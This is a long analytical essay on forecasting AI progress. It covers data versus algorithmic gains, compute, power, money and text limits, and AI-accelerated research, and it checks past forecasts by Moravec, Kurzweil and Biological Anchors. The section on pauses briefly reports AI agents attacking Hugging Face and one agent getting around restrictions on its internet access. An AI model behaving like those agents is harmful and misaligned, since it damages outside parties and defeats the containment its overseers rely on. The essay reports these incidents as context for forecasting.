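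At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0x, or 1.51x a year, and switching to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x, or 1.24x a year.

Multiplying the two gains gives 44x, but the combination of new data and new recipe did much worse than that. Its measured gain was 1.57x a year, and over six years

1.57⁶ ≈ 15x

Even at 1.65x a year, the top of the experimenters' margin of error, the total would be only about 20x.

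This shortfall is easy to miss because improvements from recipes and datasets looked independent. At one compute budget, a model that gave each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores. But even when the points add up, the compute gains multiply only if every combination of recipe and dataset gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute. The invented scores in this table show what can happen when some combinations gain more than others.

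| Combination | Score at the largest budget | Points per tenfold compute | Cut in compute that brings the score back to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 30.0 | 2 | none |
| Old recipe, new data | 35.4 | 5 | 12x |
| New recipe, old data | 31.7 | 3 | 3.7x |
| New recipe, new data | 37.1 | 6 | 15x |

New data add 5.4 points, the new recipe adds 1.7, and using both adds exactly their sum, 7.1. But the best combination loses the most when its budget shrinks. It drops 6 points for every tenfold cut, so a cut of 10^(7.1/6), or about 15x, brings it back to 30. Noise may also explain some of the real shortfall, since the experimenters trained each combination in their full grid only once.

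Because of the overlap, data's share of the gain depends on which change comes first. If the new data come first, they provide 12x and the new recipe adds only 1.25x. If the recipe comes first, it provides 3.7x and the data add 4.1x. Measured in orders of magnitude, data's share of the 15x in this experiment is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second. The Shapley method averages these to 72%.

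### Progress with the data held fixed

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which the data never change. Contestants train a model about as big as the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. A run ends when the model's loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. Contestants publish their methods, so readers can see what changed with each record.

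Gundlach estimates that the compute needed has fallen about 30-fold, or 1.61x a year from 2019 to 2026. Changes to the network's design contributed most. Using the chips more efficiently gave a gain of only about 1.1x, so nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations.

The yearly rate depends on the starting date. Gundlach counts from GPT-2's release in 2019, but the competition began in 2024, with a program that imitated GPT-2. A 30-fold gain over the two years of competition would be more than 5x a year. However, contestants tune their methods for a single target, and the competition's founder has said that some of their tricks probably won't work in larger models.

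Gundlach also led the ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which imply a gain of only 2.85x between 2019 and 2023, compared with 6.8x at the speedrun rate. He suspects that the speedrun overstates progress and that his experiments missed some innovations.

Even so, the speedrun suggests that the recipes in the 2026 experiment understate the gains from better algorithms. At 1.61x a year, efficiency would have risen about 17x in six years, compared with the 3.7x from switching recipes.

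Gundlach used attempts to reproduce GPT-2 to estimate how much data contributed to software gains. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, until it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a short passage. He needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI is thought to have used about 100 billion. To match the smallest GPT-2, he needed fewer than 10 billion, a reduction of around 10x.

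But OpenAI probably reached 100 billion tokens by training on the same text about ten times. Karpathy used each page once and balanced model size against data better. Gundlach concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it". He thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more cheaply by collecting more text of the same quality and using it well, and he guesses that better text, for a dataset of the same size, cut the cost by only 2x to 4x.

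Gundlach multiplies the speedrun's 30x by about 10x for better data and better use of data, for a total of 300x. Measured in orders of magnitude, the 10x is 40% of the total. If only the 2x to 4x from better text counts as data progress, the share falls to between 12% and 24%. These figures are uncertain, partly because OpenAI never said how many times it repeated its training text, and estimates range from 10 to 100.

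Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers another split. Karpathy's later project nanochat matches GPT-2 for about $73, down from about $43,000 originally. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold fall might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from more efficient use of chips and 8x from better data. Leaving out hardware, data would account for 45% of the gain on a log scale. Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his view was plausible, so they are not independent evidence for it.

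### Loss and benchmark scores

The 2026 experiment measured test scores, while the speedrun measures loss on a fixed text. Data usually look more important when models are judged by test scores. For example, a developer who replaces random web pages with textbooks will probably get a model that answers more exam questions correctly, but it may be no better at predicting the next word of a random web page.

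In the 2026 experiment, The Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, gave much worse OLMES scores than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because few OLMES questions resemble such material. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model newer than GPT-2, scored below GPT-2's recipe at the largest budget, even though it was better at predicting the text of FineWeb-Edu.

Better data may help explain why estimates of software progress differ so much. Ho and colleagues based their rate of 2.7x a year on loss, so better data could not have contributed much to it, as Byrnes points out. The newer estimates of 6x to 20x use benchmark scores, so some of the difference could come from data progress, although these estimates also cover later years and include some post-training.

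Millidge's claim is therefore easier to defend for benchmark performance than for loss. Gundlach is also more willing to accept it for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. How much the benchmark gains matter for forecasts of human-level AI depends on whether they carry over to real work. Benchmarks may capture progress that loss does not if developers buy data that teach skills people use in their jobs, but some of the measured progress will not be useful if the data mostly prepare models for the tests.

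### Whether larger models change the answer

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took nearly 400,000 times as much compute to train as the largest models in the 2026 experiment. The experimenters suspect that data quality matters less at that scale. A small model can hold little knowledge, so its developers must choose the text carefully. A large model can also absorb mediocre text, and very strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to go through it dozens of times.

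Small experiments can also fail to show how new designs affect large models. Many improvements keep long training runs stable or let developers spread a model over thousands of chips, and a small model needs neither. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) used 64 training runs to test Canon layers, which add little computation and let each token draw directly on the three before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, noise hid most of the benefit. In models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the layers reduced the data needed to reach a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 30%.

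Even the smaller of these runs used about 80 times as much compute as the largest run in the 2026 experiment, by the usual approximation. The estimate of a 3.7x gain from model recipes could therefore easily be too low for large models.

Data still made a large difference in the bigger runs. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's finding that 8-billion-parameter models scored 3 to 7 points higher when trained on its Nemotron-CC dataset than on two other well-known datasets. Canon layers added 0.8 points at that size, on a different set of tests. The comparison favours data but isn't quite fair, because a dataset combines many improvements, while Canon layers are one change to a network.

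Allen-Zhu's best 8-billion-parameter model also matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size with a fifteenth of the training tokens. A 30% saving from Canon layers accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in that 15-fold reduction, which leaves a factor of roughly 10 for other causes. These probably include better text, careful tuning, and the small returns Meta got from its last few trillion tokens.

The evidence from larger models doesn't settle how the shares of algorithms and data change with scale. Gundlach's reading of the GPT-2 replications fits the idea that better data help large models less, since the saving was about 10x for the smallest version and 3x to 4x for the largest. But he also notes that in tests of FineWeb, the advantage of better data levelled off and then grew again as training continued.

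### Distillation and synthetic data

Nemotron-CC contains text that language models have rewritten, and it is unclear whether this counts as better data or a better algorithm. Byrnes counts synthetic data and distillation as data improvements. One of his readers objected that a better algorithm produces the better data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games against itself, and hardly anyone would call its success data progress.

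Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises the same difficulty. Developers need a large supply of problems and a training method that can learn from them, and neither is much use without the other. An analyst who adds one and then the other will therefore attribute most of the gain to the second, whereas the recipes and datasets each accounted for more of the gain when added first.

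Distillation raises a separate question about how to count compute. Suppose a developer trains a large model, the teacher, with 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses it to train a small one with 10²³ FLOP. Training an equally good small model without a teacher would have taken 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the analyst counts | Compute per small model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The small model only | 10²³ FLOP | 10x |
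| The teacher, shared among 100 small models | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 5x |
| The whole teacher | 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.1x |

Analysts usually count only the small model's compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that hidden compute from distillation and synthetic data may strongly affect its estimates. Ho also points out in his essay for Epoch AI that such gains don't fit the idea of effective compute well, since they don't help a developer go beyond the teacher model.

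Distillation can keep lowering prices, however. Byrnes argues that a developer with a better teacher can train a smaller model to the same standard, so the price of a model that good keeps falling as teachers improve. He was replying to his reader, who thought distillation would give small models a single jump, after which they would improve only as fast as large ones. He thinks distillation explains most of the 3x yearly fall in the cost of running models. If so, that figure is weak evidence of how fast training algorithms are improving, even though it is close to the 2.7x estimated from loss.

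Ordinary text can also be hard to classify when developers don't publish it. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. Another reader offered this as evidence of large gains without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times more text from books than the open models. Nobody can tell how much the books helped without training the same network on both collections.

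### What each answer means for a forecast

If software gains come mainly from choosing better text, they depend on a finite supply of it. Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and developers can pick out its best pages only once. After that, they have to find other material or reuse the same text.

According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth? (2026)*, a developer with a fixed collection of text and a hundred times more compute should train a model about ten times as large and make about ten times as many passes through the text. Eventually loss stops falling, and more compute beyond that point raises it. Forecasters who expect text to run short should therefore cap the amount of training compute they count as useful, instead of just lowering the rate of software progress.

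Better algorithms can raise that limit. In small models, the design change tested in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier (2026)* reduced the amount of unique text needed by 16% to 20% with one pass through the data, and by 41% in a test with three passes.

Developers can also pay for new data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. If most progress comes from purchases like this, forecasters should follow spending on data much as they follow spending on chips. They should also expect the fastest progress in skills that companies think are worth buying data for.

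Millidge saw the need for so much expert material as a reason to expect AGI somewhat later. He argued that a system that needs experts to demonstrate every skill still lacks the learning ability that AGI requires. Others reply that companies could still automate most jobs within a decade by repeatedly finding a missing skill, preparing training material for it and adding the skill to the next model. The disagreement depends largely on how much learning one skill helps a model with others. Outsiders can't easily measure this because companies disclose little about their training data.

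If the main input is ideas, including ideas for making data, progress depends on research effort and its returns. AI systems that do research might be especially good at improving data, since they could test thousands of ways to filter and mix text on small models. Ho suggests in his essay for Epoch AI that data improvements may also depend less on growing compute than the big changes in network design did. He thinks better data explain the gains of the year before his essay more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do, because training compute grew little that year.

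Forethought thinks past data progress may be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve. So far, developers have mostly raised the quality of their data towards that of the best human work. To go further, they must create examples better than any that exist, which is harder than filtering text or paying experts. Forethought expects this to slow a software intelligence explosion without preventing it from accelerating. For example, if three advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each would still take less time than the one before.

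That conclusion holds only if the extra difficulty stays about the same at every step. If each advance made the next set of training examples 50% harder to produce, the three advances would take 18, 18 and 17 months, and the acceleration would almost disappear. Forethought notes that data in many areas are already close to the best human standard. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, the extra difficulty is probably small.

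## How long compute, data and research effort can keep growing

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever drives it will keep growing. The largest training run listed on Epoch AI's overview page is xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute kept growing 5x a year, as it has since 2020, the largest run at the end of 2030 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 7,000 times as much as Grok 4.

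### Chips and electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The latency limit exists because training is a long series of steps, and each step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Electricity was the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expected a single site to get between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW), so the largest runs would have to link data centres in different regions.

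A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Developers would reach it in early 2029 if training compute grew 5x a year, and in late 2029 if it grew 4x. On the central estimate, the trend can last a few more years but not until the end of 2030. The estimates are uncertain by about a factor of ten, so those dates could be about a year and a half earlier or later. In its 2025 report for Google DeepMind, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI was also fairly optimistic. It expected the largest models of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of power, and judged that both obstacles could be overcome.

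Power has been less of an obstacle so far than the 2024 study might suggest. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of capacity, already within the range for 2030. Chip production was the tightest constraint in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, rather than the processors themselves. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

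Chip supply is also growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Some of the early growth can't happen again. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that manufacturers could quickly shift that capacity to AI. Once they have shifted it, further growth requires new factories.

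Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five had 40% and their compute grew 4.5x a year while the world's grew 2.6x, they would need all of the world's AI compute in less than two years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply.

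Even then, one developer might have enough chips for the run in the 2024 study. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues use Epoch AI's figures to project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the number in August 2026. If a developer had a tenth of them, each as fast as an H100, and ran them at 40% of full speed for six months, it could do about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but it would have no chips left for customers or experiments.

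Training runs have also been getting longer, which can't continue for much longer. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, relays Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018 into 1.7x a year from more chips, 1.5x from longer runs and 1.4x from faster chips. A three-month run that grew 1.5x a year would last 15 months after four years. By then the developer might do better to wait and start later with better chips and methods. For a run that has to finish on a given date,

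effective compute ∝ L × e^(−kL)

where L is the length of the run in years and k is the rate at which chips and methods improve. The best length is 1/k. If software improves 3x a year and price-performance 1.49x, k is about 1.5, and the best length is about eight months. (The formula assumes that the developer can't change chips or methods partway through.)

### Money

Spending has so far grown fast enough to keep the trend going. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

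Larger companies do most of the building. In the third quarter, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their spending came to 2.3% of US GDP. If it doubled every year until 2029, it would reach about 18% of today's GDP, which is hard to imagine without an enormous economic return. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Unless the total is far above $1 trillion, growth would slow sharply, because the third quarter's spending was already at an annual rate of $920 billion.

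Four of the five companies, all but Microsoft, now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so they must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. That makes the trend more dependent on investors. Even so, in August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

Anthropic's later results mostly support that conclusion. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, stresses the slower growth and the return to an operating loss. But if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would grow about 4.6x in a year, slightly faster than the company's compute spending is rising. The $567 million loss also included a one-off, non-cash charge of $2 billion.

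The longer-term commitments are riskier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts them at about $895 billion, nearly seven times the company's cash and short-term investments. Only about $70 billion is due within a year, so Anthropic can meet the early payments even if growth is slower than expected, but not the later ones. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of the compute it will use in 2027 is already under contract. A loss of investor confidence would affect its compute in 2028 more than in 2027.

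At the end of 2026, demand for AI exceeds the compute available to serve it. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual prices, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning and inference

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute. If so, a forecaster who used training compute to predict which model was more capable would have picked the wrong one.

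Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more of its effort into post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. Developers had done so little reinforcement learning that at first they could increase it enormously without using much more compute overall. Suppose that pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and a third multiplies it by 5.5. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

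Training compute has become a weaker predictor of capability because the total no longer shows how the developer used it. Two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP can produce very different models if one is nearly all pre-training and the other is half reinforcement learning. The total also leaves out the compute that a finished model uses on each problem and the compute that a developer uses to find the right method. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, as Cunningham and colleagues report. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

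FLOP counts are also a poor measure of what chips can do at inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while peak computing capacity grew only 2.6x. An agent working on a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so the speed and size of a chip's memory can matter more than its arithmetic speed.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how Epoch AI estimates agent capacity, the number of requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens. One Nvidia GB300 chip has the agent capacity of eight older Nvidia H200s. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplies about 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak compute.

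The 4.6x figure is an estimate of what the hardware could do, and its 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x reflects uncertainty about chip shipments. When Epoch AI checked its method with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Growth will probably slow, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the capacity per chip of the GB300, which has 8 times that of the H200.

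Inference capacity also affects training, because much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating attempts for the training program to score. A forecaster who counts only FLOP may therefore underestimate how fast this kind of training can grow.

### Human text and its substitutes

Pre-training needs text as well as chips. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a central estimate of 2028. They had learned that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and articles, and that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance. They estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to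 1,000 trillion.

The date depends on how developers use the text. If D is the number of tokens and r is the number of tokens per parameter, the approximation C ≈ 6ND becomes

C ≈ 6 × D² / r

The Chinchilla rule implies about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training on 300 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 54 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, developers would reach that level around the start of 2028. But companies often train smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the text would run out at a tenth of that compute, which the same trend would reach in the second half of 2026.

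The shift to reinforcement learning postpones both dates, because a run that uses half its compute for reinforcement learning has less left for pretraining on text. Methods that let models learn more from the same text would also postpone them.

Developers can also generate training text with other models. The best-known warning against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). When each generation of a model learned mainly from the previous generation's output, rare kinds of text disappeared and quality fell. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that this did not happen when developers kept the original human text and added the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do. This result shows that synthetic text need not ruin a model, but not that a synthetic token is as useful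 for training as a new token written by a person.

Reinforcement learning can supply new training signals without new human text. A developer builds an environment, which is a set of automatically scored tasks, and the model learns from its own successes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned this way in early 2025, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

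In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The original models eventually solved as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning, or more. In these tests, reinforcement learning seemed to make existing abilities more reliable rather than add new ones. However, the training runs were small, and the result may not hold for the much longer runs that companies do now.

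Work in mathematics and programming is also unusually easy to score. Cunningham and colleagues think developers can expand the supply of environments more easily than they can repeat the gains from filtering web text, and that AI systems could help design new environments. Nobody has shown that environments can replace human examples for work whose quality takes months to judge. A shortage of data may therefore slow progress in some kinds of work long before it affects others.

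### Researchers and experiments

Staff numbers at frontier companies grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 1.2 million after five years, so this growth has to slow fairly soon. Cunningham and colleagues assume experiment compute has been growing about 3x a year. It can keep growing for longer than staff numbers can, but experiments need the same chips as other uses of compute.

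AI systems could make up for some of the missing growth in staff. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. That range includes the 100 million AI researchers in Davidson's example, though his were fully capable researchers in a single company. A developer with a tenth of the memory could run 3 million to 17 million copies if it served no customers. The effect on forecasts depends on how much useful research each copy can do.

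The companies' own figures suggest that AI already helps a great deal:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI, as staff judged it | About 4x | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8x | Anthropic |
| AI's research decisions better than people's | 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
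| Share of research compute used for internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

Most of these figures are weak evidence of faster research. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. OpenAI's figure measures how much its researchers use agents, not how much the agents help. Epoch AI also found that coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers was doubling about every month. That pace must end soon, because a use of compute that starts at 0.1% of the budget would take up all of it after ten doublings, or about ten months.

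Independent checks have found smaller effects. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, but it used models from early 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

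Epoch AI does research and analysis rather than training frontier models, and a model may be more useful inside the company that built it. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems in AI research, but they often fail at complex debugging. The evidence is consistent with AI speeding up many parts of research rather than replacing researchers.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

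Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's contribution to research is large enough to keep progress accelerating if human staff and compute stop growing. In their model, this happens when

(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort, much like r in the argument about a software intelligence explosion. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when its effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both grow 3x a year, so the return is 1. Each ECI point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

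For the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had little effect on productivity at the start and used the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey for the end. That gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They consider the 4x very likely too high. If the true gain were 2x, the top of METR's range, it would be about 4% per point.

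The result depends heavily on how fast software improves. If it improves 10x a year, as Ho guessed, and research effort still grows 3x, the return to research is 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. But the rapid growth in coding agents suggests that research effort is now growing faster than 3x, which would raise the threshold. The calculation makes a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026 look unlikely, but it can't rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing.

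An acceleration could also stop after a while. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute that process needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the whole field can sustain an acceleration even if no single organisation can, because improvements spread between organisations. A calculation based on one company's staff might therefore miss the acceleration. In the model, progress can also be rapid without being self-sustaining, so one fast year isn't enough to show that progress has become self-sustaining.

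### Pauses and political limits

Trends can also break because people decide to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for models close to release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). It did so after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped because it did not trust its safeguards, not because it had run out of chips, power, money or data.

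These pauses probably had little effect on the longer trend. At 5x a year, training compute grows about 6% in two weeks. By mid-November, Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A single pause delays later models by at most its own length, and by less if the company keeps buying chips during it. Frequent pauses would slow growth more. If developers lost two weeks every quarter and never caught up, training compute would grow about 3.9x a year instead of 5x.

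Governments and voters can impose longer delays. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress after many of their candidates campaigned against data centres. Forecasters can use measured quantities to estimate when electricity or text will run short, but they have no comparable trend for estimating the chance that a company or legislature will call a halt.

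## What each approach predicted and what happened

Most forecast dates for human-level AI are still in the future, and people disagree about what would count as reaching it. But many forecasters also assumed growth rates for prices, spending or software progress, or predicted earlier milestones, and some of these can already be checked.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's price curves

Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. At the end of the 1970s, he thought that a supercomputer could reach 10¹² operations a second, his estimate of the brain's speed at the time, within about 20 years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did. ASCI Red, which Intel built for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, reached that speed in June 1997. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech's machine reached that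 speed in 2004 for about $6 million.

In 1998 Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. Today's prices are for FLOP, so we have to convert from instructions to check this. Grace (2015) used a formula from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that converts 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. Counting one instruction as one FLOP gives 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The table applies both conversions to cheap consumer hardware running at its peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The last two rows count only the graphics card.

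| Date | Price of 10⁹ FLOP a second | Moravec's brain at 3 × 10¹³ | Moravec's brain at 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 7.85 cents | $2,400 | $7,900 |
| November 2020 | 3.14 cents | $940 | $3,100 |
| September 2022 | 1.94 cents | $580 | $1,900 |
| March 2025 | 1.23 cents | $370 | $1,200 |

Computers reached the target in 2020 under the first conversion and had nearly reached it by 2025 under the second. However, few programs can use a graphics card's full speed. Grace put the price of 10⁹ FLOP a second at about $3 in 2015, close to the $1 on Moravec's curve but nearly 40 times the price in the table. Moravec's forecast looks best for programs that run well on graphics chips, such as neural networks.

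By 2009 Moravec thought closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because computer prices were falling more slowly. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown and expected prices to keep falling about tenfold every four years. In the decade after she wrote, the price in the table fell only about sixfold. Moravec was right that progress could slow, but his original date has still held up well.

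Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much further off. He expected $2,000 to buy about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020. In November 2020 it bought about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, roughly 300 times less. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every 18 months since 1997, not every 12 as he assumed. Many AI programs can use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 32-bit arithmetic but ran 16 times as fast on a 2022 graphics card. Counting 8-bit operations would shrink Kurzweil's error but not remove it. He has also long predicted human-level AI for 2029, which can't be scored yet.

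### Whether Moravec dated the machine or its hardware

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Several readers objected that the real Moravec had predicted only when the hardware would be ready. In the passage they thought Yudkowsky had in mind, Moravec predicted that $10 million supercomputers would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 home computers by 2030. These readers took him to mean that serious work on the software would begin only once researchers had such machines.

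Moravec's own wording encouraged the confusion. In *Mind Children*, he predicted "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028, and elsewhere gave a "predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" that depends on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Even his 2004 account of how his predictions for human-level robots had changed consists mostly of hardware dates.

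Moravec gave his clearest forecast for the machine itself in *Rise of the Robots*, published a year after the 1998 book. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, at least a decade after he expected the hardware to be cheap. It is therefore unfair to count 2010 as a failed forecast of human-level AI.

One of Moravec's forecasts for machines failed. In the same article, he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He thought 5,000 MIPS would be enough. By his own figures, home computers had about 10,000 MIPS in 2009, but nobody was selling a robot that could do all these chores. Small robot vacuum cleaners, which he also predicted, did become common.

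The absence of the robots Moravec predicted is a better test of his approach than any price, because it bears on whether ability follows from hardware. He proposed this test himself, writing that if he was wrong, robots would still lack some animal skills even after computers were powerful enough. If a lizard's skills need more than 5,000 MIPS, as his supporters could argue, then his conversion from nerve tissue to computing power is wrong, and his estimate for the human brain relies on the same conversion.

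### Biological Anchors, input by input

John Crox updated the inputs to Davidson's model in 2025 with newer figures from Epoch AI. A year later, Alexander used Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on software progress. They had expected software to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200% a year.

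| Input | Cotra's growth per year | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4x | about 2.5x (Crox) |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | 1.3x for graphics chips from 2006 to 2021, 1.5x for AI chips since 2023 |
| Length of training runs | no change | longer |
| Training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x (Alexander) or 4x to 5x (Crox) |
| Software | 1.3x | 3x |
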